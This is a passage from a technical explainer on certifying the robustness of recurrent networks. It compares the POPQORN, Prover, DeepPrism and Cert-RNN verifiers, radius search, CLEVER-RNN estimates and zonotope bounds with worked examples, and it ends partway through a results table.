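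No other pair of bounding planes has a smaller average gap. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre, which is the mean of its heights at two opposite corners. An upper plane must be at least 0 at (−1, 0) and at least 0.731 at (1, 1), so its average is at least 0.3655. A lower plane can be at most 0 at (1, 0) and at most 0.269 at (−1, 1), so its average is at most 0.1345, and the average gap is therefore at least 0.231.

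A constant bound also discards the product's dependence on variables that affect the rest of the network. Suppose class A scores σ(v)z and class B scores 0.2z − 0.01. Class A always scores higher because the gate never falls below 0.269. With the constant 0 as the lower bound for A, the lower bound on the margin drops to −0.19 at z = 1, and the proof fails. With the plane 0.269z, the margin is at least 0.069z + 0.01, which is positive for every z in the range.

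In this example the best planes happen to depend on z alone. If z lies between 1 and 2 instead, the slope in v matters as well:

| Bounds for σ(v)z, v from −1 to 1, z from 1 to 2 | Smallest average gap |
|---|---|
| constants | 1.193 |
| lines in z alone | 0.693 |
| lines in v alone | 0.514 |
| planes | 0.231 |

For example, the upper plane 0.3v + 0.594z − 0.024 and the lower plane 0.3v + 0.406z + 0.024 give the last figure to within rounding. POPQORN uses planes. Ko and colleagues compared constants, lines and planes for LSTMs in an appendix to their paper. They note that constants are always available as a fallback, since a continuous function has a maximum and a minimum on any closed rectangle.

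The slope in v is particularly useful in a GRU because the update gate appears twice, with opposite signs. Suppose the old state and the new content of some unit are both exactly 0.5. The new state is then 0.5, whatever the gate's value. If v lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier bounds each of the two products by constants, it gets a range of 0.269 to 0.731 for the new state. On the same range of v, the sigmoid lies within 0.0071 of the line 0.5 + 0.231v, and its complement within 0.0071 of 0.5 − 0.231v. If the verifier uses these lines to bound the products instead, the terms in v cancel when it adds the bounds, and the range shrinks to 0.493 to 0.507.

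### Back-substitution through an LSTM cell

The verifier begins with the class score S a(m) + e, as in a plain network. Let y_o, y_f, y_i and y_g be the pre-activations of the output gate, the forget gate, the input gate and the new content. For a unit with a positive output weight, a lower bound on the score needs a lower plane for the output product:

σ(y_o) tanh(c) ≥ A y_o + B c + C

If the output weight is negative, the verifier uses the upper plane. With either plane, the bound becomes linear in y_o and the cell state c(m).

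The verifier next replaces c(m) by its definition, which contains the forget product and the input product. The sign of the coefficient on c(m) determines whether both products need lower planes or upper planes. The bound is now linear in the old cell state c(m−1) and the four pre-activations y_f, y_i, y_g and y_o. The pre-activations are linear in the frame x(m) and the old state a(m−1), so the verifier can substitute their definitions exactly.

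Unlike in a plain network, two vectors from the previous step now remain: a(m−1) and c(m−1). Because a(m−1) is the output gate times the tanh of c(m−1), the verifier bounds a(m−1) first and adds the resulting coefficient on c(m−1) to the existing one. It uses the sign of the total to choose the next planes.

The frame x(m) also appears in each of the four pre-activations. The verifier sums the four sets of coefficients before applying Hölder's inequality, so the bound assumes the same perturbation of the frame for all four gates rather than a separate worst case for each.

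The planes still allow some impossible combinations. Each pair of planes holds on the whole rectangle given by the ranges of v and z. But v and z depend on the same frames, so the pairs of values that can occur may fill only part of the rectangle. For example, if v always equals 2z − 1, the corner with v = −1 and z = 1 never occurs, yet the lower plane must still pass below the surface there.

The ranges again come from earlier time steps, but there are more of them. At each time step, an LSTM unit needs a range for each of its four pre-activations and one for its cell state, plus six planes, two for each product. For 32 units and 14 time steps, that makes 2,688 planes for each radius the verifier tries.

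### POPQORN's gradient descent

Ko and colleagues treat the choice of a plane as a constrained optimisation problem and solve it by gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps. For a lower plane, the constraint is that

A v + B z + C ≤ σ(v)z at every point of the rectangle

and likewise for σ(v)tanh(z). The optimisation looks for a close fit among the planes that satisfy this constraint.

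The constraint covers infinitely many points, so the program has to find the one where the plane comes closest to violating it. This point moves whenever the coefficients change. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore counts six unknowns for a lower plane of σ(v)tanh(z): the three coefficients, the two coordinates of the point, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. If the surface lies on or above the plane at this point, the plane is valid everywhere, so the proof depends on locating the point correctly. The paper also criticises POPQORN's search for requiring a lot of computation and not being guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

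The search is slow. On a server with 16 graphics cards, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 inputs for LSTMs with four time steps, or roughly 14 seconds per input. With fourteen time steps, they needed about a day, or 86 seconds per input.

The resulting radii compare well with those for plain networks. With 32 hidden units and four time steps, the average certified l-infinity radius was 0.0202 for the LSTM and 0.0190 for the plain network. With fourteen time steps, the averages were 0.0099 and 0.0083. Successful attacks on the two networks were about the same size at four steps, 0.2546 and 0.2561, so the LSTM was probably not much more robust. The products therefore don't seem to make the bounds much looser, even though each plane is harder to find than a line. With 128 units and four time steps, however, the LSTM had the smaller radius, 0.0218 against 0.0243.

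Ko and colleagues also derived bounds for GRUs, but their main experiments cover only plain networks and LSTMs.

### Prover's linear program

Prover, the verifier introduced in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, first finds a plane that fits well but may be invalid in places, then moves the plane just far enough to make it valid.

Ideally, the lower plane would minimise the volume between itself and the surface, subject to lying below the surface at every point. Prover replaces the rectangle with a random sample of points (v₁, z₁) to (v_n, z_n), 100 of them in its experiments. Writing h for either of the two products, it solves

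minimise Σ [ h(v_j, z_j) − (A v_j + B z_j + C) ], summed over j from 1 to n

subject to A v_j + B z_j + C ≤ h(v_j, z_j) for every j

The values of h at the sampled points are known, so the only unknowns are A, B and C. These appear linearly in both the sum and the constraints, so the problem is a linear program with three variables, which standard solvers solve exactly and quickly. A second program of the same kind gives the upper plane.

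The plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points. Prover therefore computes the smallest value of

F(v, z) = h(v, z) − (A v + B z + C)

over the whole rectangle. If this minimum is negative, the plane is too high by that amount somewhere. Adding the minimum to C lowers the plane until it just touches the surface, and from then on F is nowhere negative. The plane is then a valid lower bound at every point, however poor the sample was.

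The proof is only as good as this minimum, so Prover computes it by formula instead of by search. A smooth function on a rectangle takes its smallest value at a corner, at a point on a side where its slope along the side is zero, or at an interior point where both of its partial derivatives are zero. For the product σ(v)z, the calculation is short:

- In the interior there is no minimum, because the surface is a saddle and subtracting a plane does not change that.
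- On a side where v is fixed, F is linear in z, so its smallest value is at a corner.
- On a side where z is fixed, write s for σ(v). The slope is zero where s(1 − s) = A/z, a quadratic equation with at most two solutions.

Prover has to evaluate F at no more than eight points: the four corners and up to two points on each of two sides.

For σ(v)tanh(z), write t for tanh(z). A side with fixed v gives the equation 1 − t² = B/s, and a side with fixed z gives s(1 − s) = A/t. In the interior, both partial derivatives must be zero:

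s(1 − s) t = A and s(1 − t²) = B

Solving the first equation for t and inserting the result into the second leaves an equation in s alone:

s²(1 − s)² − B s(1 − s)² − A² = 0

It has degree four, so there are at most four interior candidates. Prover also checks up to two candidates on each side and the four corners, for a total of at most 16 points.

The shift usually loosens the bound only slightly. Take the rectangle from before, with v between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, and suppose that no sampled point has v below −0.9. The plane 0.289z then lies below the surface at every sampled point, since σ(−0.9) = 0.289. At the corner (−1, 1), however, the surface is only 0.269 high, so F is −0.020 there, its minimum. Prover therefore lowers the plane to 0.289z − 0.020, which has an average height of 0.124, compared with 0.1345 for the best lower plane.

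The loss shrinks as the sample grows. Prover comes with a proof that, with high probability, the volume between plane and surface approaches the smallest possible value. The sampling approach comes from earlier work on image classifiers under geometric changes such as rotation, where finding the shift required a computationally intensive branch-and-bound search. Prover can use closed formulas for the shift instead because the two gate products are so simple.

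As with the ReLU lines, the closest-fitting plane does not necessarily give the best certificate. Prover can also combine several planes for the same product, choosing the mixture based on the margin to be proved.

Prover's planes take little enough computation to be used on larger networks than POPQORN can handle. Its developers report that POPQORN does not scale to their speech classifiers, one of which has two stacked LSTM layers of 32 units and takes recordings averaging 14.7 frames. They also apply Prover to a motion-sensor classifier with four stacked layers of 256 units. *STR-Cert* (2024), a method for certifying models that read text in images, uses Prover's planes for its LSTM layers.

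### DeepPrism's volume and surface

Prover computes the upper and lower planes by solving separate optimisation problems. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (AAAI 2026) criticises this because it ignores the relationship between the two planes. Its verifier, DeepPrism, looks for planes that give a small volume and surface area to the solid between them, which has the sides of the rectangle as its walls.

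The volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. DeepPrism can therefore use this central distance, called the height, in place of the volume. The exact surface area contains square roots, which a linear program cannot handle. The developers replace it with a simpler measure of how steeply the planes tilt: for each plane, add up the differences in height between the four corners and the centre, ignoring their signs. They prove that the surface area grows with this sum. DeepPrism then minimises

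α × height + (1 − α) × sum of the corner differences

over the six coefficients of the two planes, subject to one lying above the surface and the other below it. The weight α is 0.674. The developers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one that gave the largest average lower bound on the margin.

DeepPrism solves for both planes in one program, but optimising each plane separately would give the same result. The height is the upper plane's value at the centre minus the lower plane's, the corner differences are also a sum of one part for each plane, and no constraint involves both planes. The volume between the planes is the volume from the lower plane to the surface plus the volume from the surface to the upper plane, and Prover minimises both approximately from its samples. DeepPrism adds a preference for flatter planes to this criterion.

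This preference can settle ties in volume. For σ(v)z with v between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, the planes 0.731z and 0.183(v + 1) + 0.366z are both valid upper bounds. Apart from rounding, they have the same average height and therefore the same volume beneath them. The corner differences add up to 1.46 for the first plane and 0.73 for the second, so DeepPrism prefers the second.

With the published weight, however, the formula prefers flatter planes even when they are looser. On the same rectangle, the constants 0 and 0.731 have an average gap of 0.731 and no corner differences, so they score 0.674 × 0.731 = 0.493. The planes 0.269z and 0.731z, which have the smallest possible volume, have an average gap of 0.231 and corner differences of 2.0, so they score 0.674 × 0.231 + 0.326 × 2.0 = 0.808, which is worse. The best score is 0.485, from the tilted upper plane in the last paragraph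 and the constant 0 below, with an average gap of 0.366. The constant 0 is also the bound that failed to prove that class A beats class B in the earlier example.

Replacing any upper plane with a constant at the plane's highest point keeps the bound valid. It raises the height at the centre by at most half the sum of the corner differences and reduces that sum to zero. The replacement therefore improves the score whenever 1 − α is larger than α/2, or equivalently when the weight α is below 2/3. The same holds for the lower plane, so the formula always selects constants for any such weight. The weight that the developers found to work best is only just above this threshold.

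If the code follows the printed formula, something other than a close fit must explain DeepPrism's results. Flat planes may help because their small slopes reduce the effect of early slack on the final score. The DeepPrism paper does not test this explanation.

As in Prover, the constraints must hold at every point of the rectangle, but a linear program can enforce them at only finitely many points. DeepPrism's height does not depend on the sample, but the validity of its planes does, so a certified radius is proved only if the planes get the same kind of shift that Prover applies. The DeepPrism paper describes this shift for Prover but not for its own method.

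### How many images each method certifies

The DeepPrism paper compares its verifier with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a verifier that carries sets of possible states forward through the network, using its own runs of all three on LSTMs that classify MNIST digits. For each network, it draws 100 random test images, skips those the network misclassifies, and counts the images that each verifier can prove safe at an l-infinity radius of 0.012 within 120 seconds. Each verifier uses a single plane, or its own equivalent, on each side of a product.

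| Frames | Units per layer | Stacked layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The numbers are counts of images certified, out of 100, at a fixed radius of 0.012. They do not measure how much larger a radius DeepPrism could certify for a given image. If many of the certified radii were just below 0.012, a method can certify many more images by enlarging each radius slightly.

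For the smallest network, DeepPrism certified 38 more images than Prover at four frames and 39 more at seven. These differences are too large to be explained by which 100 images were drawn. The advantage falls to seven images when the layer has 64 units, mainly because Prover's count rises from 45 to 81. The choice of planes evidently matters much more for some networks than for others, but one network per configuration is too few to tell which.

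The gains on other data are smaller. On the Google Speech Commands recordings, verification accuracy at the quietest perturbation tested was 46 for DeepPrism, 44 for Prover and 20 for RNN-Guard. At ten decibels louder, DeepPrism and Prover both reached 14. On film reviews with a radius of 0.05, the three scored 84, 77 and 51. The developers chose the weight α for its effect on the margin, so if they tuned it on the MNIST images, DeepPrism's lead there would come partly from the tuning.

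DeepPrism took between 11 and 22 per cent longer than Prover on the MNIST networks, although it solves one linear program for each product where Prover solves two. RNN-Guard took about four times as long as Prover. The developers found that once a verifier combines several planes for each product, how it chooses each plane makes little difference to the number of images it certifies.

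## Searching for the largest radius that can be certified

The bounds in the last two sections can only test whether a given radius can be certified. A verifier has to try several radii to find the largest one it can certify for an input, because the bounding lines change with ε and no formula gives the answer.

In the example network, one uncertain ReLU with the chord slope turned a linear equation into a quadratic one. Each additional uncertain ReLU nests another fraction containing ε inside the earlier ones, and for tanh, even the point where a line touches the curve has no simple formula. Ko and colleagues therefore search for the radius numerically.

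### The test at one radius

A radius passes POPQORN's test if the lower bound γ_L for the predicted class c exceeds the upper bound γ_U for every rival class j. The search counts equal bounds as a failure, which is cautious because the prediction for two equal scores depends on how the program breaks ties.

The test also works for one rival at a time. The largest ε at which the lower bound for c exceeds the upper bound for a rival j is a certified radius against j alone, so no perturbation within it can make j outscore c. This is useful when one mistake is much worse than the others, such as classifying a spoken "stop" as "go". The radius against all rivals is the smallest of these individual radii. A verifier can find it in a single search by testing every rival at each radius it tries.

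### Bounding the margin directly

Subtracting the rival's output weights before back-substitution helps even when the uncertain quantity doesn't cancel completely. Suppose a hidden quantity h lies between 1 and 2, the predicted class scores h, and its rival scores 0.8h. Bounded separately, the predicted class scores at least 1 and the rival at most 1.6, so the test fails. But the margin is 0.2h, which is at least 0.2, so a verifier that bounds the margin directly succeeds.

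In a whole network, this joint bound avoids looseness that comes from bounding the two classes separately. If a hidden unit has a positive weight for both classes, separate bounds use its lower line for the predicted class and its upper line for the rival, as though the unit could have two values at once. The joint bound uses one line, chosen by the sign of the difference between the two weights.

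Separate bounds also assume a different worst perturbation for each class. Let the coefficients on some frame be (5, −12) for the predicted class and (4, −12) for the rival, with an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Perturbing the frame can lower the first score by up to 1.7 or raise the second by up to 1.6, so the separate bounds allow the margin to fall by 3.3. But these two changes require opposite perturbations, so they can't happen together. The margin's coefficients are (1, 0), so perturbing the frame can lower it by at most 0.1.

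When both calculations use the same lines, the joint bound is never worse than the separate ones, and it takes no extra work. For ten classes, the separate test needs ten back-substitutions from the scores (one lower bound and nine upper bounds), while the joint test needs nine. Some verifiers still compare separate bounds, including MaxLin, a verifier for image classifiers introduced in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). The DeepPrism paper, *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, instead states its condition in terms of the gap between the true class's score and each other class's score, which must never fall below zero.

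### The binary search

A binary search keeps track of the largest radius that has passed and the smallest that has failed, and halves the interval between them by testing the midpoint. The search starts without a failed radius, so the program must first find one, usually by doubling the radius. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls it natural and common to start at 0.01, double until the test fails, and then bisect a fixed number of times.

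In the example network, class B always scores 0.6, so separate and joint bounds give the same result. With the chord slope, a search that starts at 0.2 proceeds as follows:

| Radius tested | Lower bound on A's score | Result | Largest pass | Smallest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.800 | pass | 0.2 | none yet |
| 0.4 | 0.450 | fail | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.617 | pass | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.532 | fail | 0.3 | 0.35 |
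| 0.325 | 0.574 | fail | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| 0.3125 | 0.595 | fail | 0.3 | 0.3125 |
| 0.30625 | 0.606 | pass | 0.30625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.309375 | 0.601 | pass | 0.309375 | 0.3125 |

The search converges to the solution of the quadratic equation, about 0.310. More tests would add decimal places, but the result would stay well below the maximum safe radius of 0.4 because a bound based on the chord slope cannot certify a larger radius.

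POPQORN stops after a set number of rounds or when the interval is narrower than a given tolerance. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same two stopping conditions for a search with feed-forward ReLU networks.

The program should return the largest radius that passed. MaxLin's printed algorithm instead runs for 15 rounds and returns the next candidate, which it has not tested. On the example network, doing this after the third test would return 0.35 without a proof that it is safe. After 15 rounds the two radii usually differ very little, but the returned one is still not strictly certified.

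### A failure below a pass

A perturbation set contains every perturbation set of smaller radius around the same input, so if a radius passes the test, all smaller radii are safe too. Some smaller radii might still fail the test, because the verifier chooses new lines at each radius and may choose worse ones.

This can happen in a variant of the example network whose recurrent weight is −1:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

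h2 = ReLU(x2 − h1)

Let A's score be h2 again, B's score −0.5, and the input (−0.1, 0.2). Since h2 is never negative, the network always predicts A and every radius is safe. A verifier that uses CROWN's area rule nevertheless gets these results:

| Radius | Computed range of x2 − h1 | Slope of the lower line | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.6 to 0.65 | 1 | −0.1 | fail |
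| 0.6 | −0.9 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | pass |

At radius 0.45, the positive part of the range is longer, so the rule picks slope 1, and the lower bound on h2 drops to −0.6. At 0.6, the negative part is longer, so the rule picks slope 0, which gives the exact minimum of h2. A binary search that fails at 0.45 discards all larger radii and ends near 0.4. That radius is safe, but it is not the largest one this verifier can certify.

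Some bounds rule out such gaps. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) uses a bound on a classifier's confidence that always rises with the radius, so bisection finds the one radius at which the bound reaches a chosen level. POPQORN computes its bounds for gated networks by gradient descent, which may find a worse plane at a slightly smaller radius, so its search could miss larger certifiable radii in the same way.

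A complete verifier avoids this problem in principle, because an adversarial example at one radius is also an adversarial example at every larger radius. *QVIP* (2022) searches this way with an exact verifier for quantised networks, which compute with numbers of limited precision. The search finds the exact maximum safe radius if the radius can take only fixed-point values, but for real-valued radii it can only narrow the interval that contains the maximum.

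Time limits reintroduce the uncertainty. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tried 20 radii up to 0.4 for each pair of image and network, then moved in steps of 0.002 up from the largest radius found safe and down from the smallest found unsafe. Each query had a one-hour limit, and many timed out, particularly near the change from safe to unsafe, where a search for the maximum safe radius has to run most of its tests.

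### One radius for every input, or one radius for all

Searching for a radius often takes ten or more tests per input. Using 16 graphics cards, Ko and colleagues took 4 hours to process 1,000 LSTM inputs with four frames, or roughly 4 minutes of one card's time per input. The same number of inputs with fourteen frames took a day, or roughly 23 minutes of one card's time per input. The number of planes per test grows only 3.5-fold from four frames to fourteen, but the running time grew sixfold, presumably because the number of back-substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length.

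The alternative is to fix one radius in advance, test each input once, and report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. This takes much less computation and suits applications with a known limit on the perturbation. But it gives less information than a radius for every input, which shows how many inputs can be certified at 0.01 or 0.02. Certified accuracy at 0.01 doesn't show whether the certified inputs would also pass at 0.02, or by how much the others failed.

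For an LSTM with four time steps and 32 units, Ko and colleagues report that their verifier, POPQORN, certified a mean l-infinity radius of 0.0202, with a standard deviation of 0.0055. Whatever the distribution, at least 69 per cent of the radii must therefore have been above 0.012. In the DeepPrism paper's comparison at a radius of 0.012, Prover certified 45 of 100 images for an LSTM of the same size. POPQORN isn't necessarily the tighter method, because the two papers trained their networks separately, and a fair comparison would run both verifiers on the same network and inputs. Ko and colleagues' radii would also be larger if they covered one rival class per image instead of all nine.

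### POPQORN's radii on MNIST

Ko and colleagues trained seven plain recurrent networks and five LSTMs on MNIST digits divided into 4, 7 or 14 frames. For each network and each of three norms, they computed POPQORN's certified radius, a statistical estimate called CLEVER-RNN, and the size of the perturbations an attack found.

The attack adapts a well-known method by Carlini and Wagner. It gives priority to changing the class and then shrinks the perturbation. Its reported size is the largest movement of any frame, so it uses the same unit as the certified radius. The l-infinity averages are:

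| Network | Time steps | Units | Certified (POPQORN) | Estimate (CLEVER-RNN) | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain | 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 | 14 |
| Plain | 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.1405 | 0.3537 | 15 |
| Plain | 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain | 7 | 64 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 | 20 |
| Plain | 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 35 |
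| Plain | 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 38 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 4 | 64 | 0.0218 | 0.1032 | 0.2893 | 13 |
| LSTM | 4 | 128 | 0.0218 | 0.1227 | 0.3303 | 15 |
| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |

### CLEVER-RNN, an estimate without a guarantee

CLEVER-RNN relies on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is g at the original input and can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, it stays positive up to a distance of g/L. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved this for networks in general. L is a Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth function is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region.

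Finding that largest value exactly is hard, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes gradients at random points near the input, keeps the largest norms, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. CLEVER uses the finite upper end of this distribution as its estimate of L.

Ko and colleagues adapted the score to sequences. Each frame has its own allowance of ε, so they estimate a separate constant L(t) for the gradient with respect to each frame and add them up:

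CLEVER-RNN = the smaller of g / (L(1) + … + L(m)) and ε₀

Here ε₀ is the radius of the region in which the gradients are sampled. The score cannot exceed ε₀ because the samples contain no information about inputs outside that region.

In the original example network the margin is 0.6, and with ε₀ = 0.5 the true constant is 1 for both frames. The score is then 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is below the maximum safe radius of 0.4. But the gradient with respect to the first frame is 0 wherever x1 is negative. If x1 were negative at every sampled point, the estimate of L(1) would be 0 and the score would be 0.5, which is not safe. That is very unlikely here, since x1 is positive in 70 per cent of the region, but a large network can be steep in a far smaller share of the region.

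Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, deliberately made CLEVER fail by putting a staircase function, with flat steps joined by very short, steep ramps, in front of an ordinary network. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but almost every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER gives it a high robustness score. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also noted that sigmoid units can produce the same effect by accident if they saturate so far that the computer rounds their gradients to zero. LSTM gates are sigmoid units, so this objection applies to recurrent networks as well.

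Later that year, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a non-differentiable input transformation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The resulting score still isn't a proof, and the method deals only with transformations the user knows about, whereas Goodfellow's concern was that users may not notice when gradients have vanished.

POPQORN's experiments show signs of overestimation even without a deliberate trick. For five of the twelve networks, the l1 estimate exceeded the attack size. All five have seven or fourteen time steps, and one is the plain network with fourteen time steps and 64 units. The l-infinity scores look more plausible, between 2.5 and 3.3 times smaller than the attacks, but they are not guaranteed to be safe.

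### The gap between certificate and attack

For the plain network with four steps and 32 units, the average maximum safe radius is between 0.0190 and 0.2561. Loose bounds and weak attacks both widen this interval, and we cannot tell from its width alone how much each contributes.

The gap between the attack and the certified radius also depends on the norm. For this network, the attack's perturbation is 13 times the certified radius in l-infinity, 6.8 times in l2 and 4.9 times in l1. The factor of 13 therefore reflects the verifier, the attack and the norm together, and does not measure how fragile the network is.

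Changes in the gap are more informative. In l-infinity, the steady attack sizes already suggested that longer sequences shrink the certified radius mainly by loosening the bounds. The l2 results for plain networks with 32 units suggest the same when measured over the whole sequence. The attack sizes for 4, 7 and 14 steps are nearly constant at 2.75, 2.73 and 2.84, while the certified radius falls by more than half. The attack size per frame does fall, from 1.3768 at four steps to 0.7577 at fourteen.

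By contrast, widening the plain four-step networks from 32 to 128 units raises the certified radius by 28 per cent and the attack size by 38 per cent. Because the certified radius is a lower bound on the true safe radius and the attack size is an upper bound, the increase in both is reasonable evidence that the wider networks are harder to fool, at least in this experiment.

Certified radii also vary less between images than attack sizes do. For the plain network with four steps and 32 units, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the mean for the certified radius and about half the mean for the attack size. If the attack sizes reflect real differences between images, the certified radii reflect only part of those differences, and an image with a small certified radius may still be fairly robust.

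A tighter verifier can show directly that loose bounds caused some of the gap. *Cert-RNN*, which presents a later verifier for recurrent networks, reports certified radii 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's on average for one small plain network that reads digits as pen strokes. Both methods used the same network and inputs, so the whole improvement comes from tighter bounds.

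## Carrying sets forward: intervals and zonotopes

Back-substitution starts at a score and works backwards to the frames. A verifier can also start with the set of all perturbed frames and push it forward through the network, one time step at a time. Each step gives a set that contains every state the network could be in, and the final set contains every possible combination of scores.

The exact set of states soon becomes too complicated to store, so the verifier encloses it in a simple shape. The slides for *Cert-RNN* list boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra in order from fastest to most precise.

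### Intervals

A box gives each unit its own range. To find the lowest value of a pre-activation, the verifier takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. Tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives the range of the result. This method, interval propagation, takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

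On the example network, intervals certify the maximum safe radius of 0.4. For ε = 0.3, x1 lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.5. The sum h1 + x2 is then at least 0 + 0.7, and class A's margin is at least 0.1. For every ε above 0.2, the bound on the margin is 0.4 − ε, which stays positive until ε reaches 0.4. Intervals succeed here because all the weights are positive, so every unit reaches its lowest value at the same perturbed input.

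Intervals bound each value separately, so they lose the dependence between values computed from the same state. In trained networks, which have both positive and negative weights, this can make the bounds too loose. For example, suppose a state h between 0 and 0.5 reaches a later unit by two paths, with weights 1 and −1. The unit receives h − h, which is always 0, but intervals give −0.5 to 0.5.

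### Zonotopes

A zonotope records common causes. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms:

z = α₀ + α₁η₁ + α₂η₂ + … + α_Nη_N, with every η between −1 and 1

If h = 0.25 + 0.25η₁, then h − h is exactly 0 because the η₁ terms cancel. z ranges from α₀ minus the sum of the absolute values of its η coefficients to α₀ plus that sum.

*Cert-RNN* (2021) contains a small worked example with a single frame of two numbers, p = 1 and q = −1, and an l-infinity radius of 1. The perturbed frame is p = 1 + η₁ and q = −1 + η₂. The network has two tanh units with these pre-activations:

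y₁ = 2q = −2 + 2η₂

y₂ = p − q + 1 = 3 + η₁ − η₂

This affine step (weighted sums plus a bias) is exact for zonotopes. The ranges of y₁ and y₂ are −4 to 0 and 1 to 5. If a later unit added y₁ and y₂, the zonotope would give 1 + η₁ + η₂, which correctly ranges from −1 to 3, while intervals would give −3 to 5.

The activation step does lose precision. The verifier encloses tanh between two parallel lines, multiplies the zonotope by their slope, shifts it to the middle of the two lines, and adds a new noise term for half the gap between them. On the range −4 to 0, the lines have slope 0.2498 and intercepts −0.5370 and 0, so the first state is

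h₁ = 0.2498 y₁ − 0.2685 + 0.2685η₃ = −0.768 + 0.500η₂ + 0.269η₃

The second state is 0.952 + 0.060η₁ − 0.060η₂ + 0.072η₄. The radius is safe because the first class's score, h₁, is at most 0, while the second class's score, h₂ + 1, is at least 1.762.

The figure printed in the paper omits the shift to the middle of the lines, so its range for the second class, 0.988 to 1.370, excludes even the unperturbed score of 1.995. The verdict is still the same in this case.

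### Choosing parallel lines for tanh

The two lines must be parallel because one noise term can move a line up and down but cannot tilt it. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for feed-forward networks, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the range and draws its lines through the end points. Cert-RNN instead uses the slope of the chord and draws the lines as tangents with this slope, or through an end point if the tangent would touch the curve outside the range.

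On a range that lies on one side of zero, the chord's slope gives the smallest possible gap. On a range that crosses zero it may not, as the range from −1 to 1 shows:

| Rule | Slope | Gap between the lines | Resulting range of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants (a box) | 0 | 1.523 | −0.762 to 0.762 |
| DeepZ | 0.420 | 0.683 | −0.762 to 0.762 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.762 | 0.163 | −0.843 to 0.843 |
| Smallest gap | 0.816 | 0.109 | −0.871 to 0.871 |

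A smaller gap shrinks the new noise term and keeps a closer link to the original causes, but it makes the range wider than the true one. Cert-RNN lists among its limitations that it minimises the new noise term, although the best zonotope would have the smallest range.

### Products of gates

For a gate multiplied by a tanh, Cert-RNN has a coarse method and a fine one. The coarse method first encloses the two factors separately and then multiplies them. If G and T are the midpoints of their ranges and δ_G and δ_T the deviations from them, the product is

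(G + δ_G)(T + δ_T) = GT + G δ_T + T δ_G + δ_G δ_T

Only the last term is nonlinear, and its magnitude is at most a quarter of the product of the two intervals' widths. For a gate between 0.269 and 0.731 and a tanh between 0 and 0.762, this bound is 0.088. The method is fast, but it adds three noise terms per product, one each for the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication.

The fine method treats σ(v)tanh(z) as a single surface and encloses it between two parallel planes, which adds one noise term. The formulas for the planes have nine cases, depending on whether each variable's range is positive, is negative or crosses zero. The formulas for σ(v)z have three cases, depending on the range of z.

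When both ranges are positive, the planes run parallel to the two diagonals that join opposite corners of the surface. The lower plane contains the lower diagonal. The upper plane is tangent to the surface, which Cert-RNN justifies by calling the surface concave. But near z = 0 the surface is a saddle, and a tangent plane there cuts through it. With v and z both between 0 and 1, the printed formula puts the point of contact near v = 0.14 and z = 0.37. At v = 1 and z = 0.69, the upper plane is at 0.415, below the surface at 0.437. The proof for this case derives the slopes and the lower plane but does not cover the upper one. Prover's correction, which moves a plane by its largest violation over the whole rectangle, would repair the bound. Unless Cert-RNN's code includes a correction of this kind, its radii for LSTMs are not strictly certified. Its radii for plain networks do not depend on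 these planes.

### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Cert-RNN's developers compared it with POPQORN on 17 networks that classify digits, using 1,000 correctly classified inputs for each. Only one frame moved at a time. They searched for a radius for each frame separately and kept the smallest. Some of the results for networks with 32 units:

| Network | Time steps | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
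|---|---|---|---|---|---|
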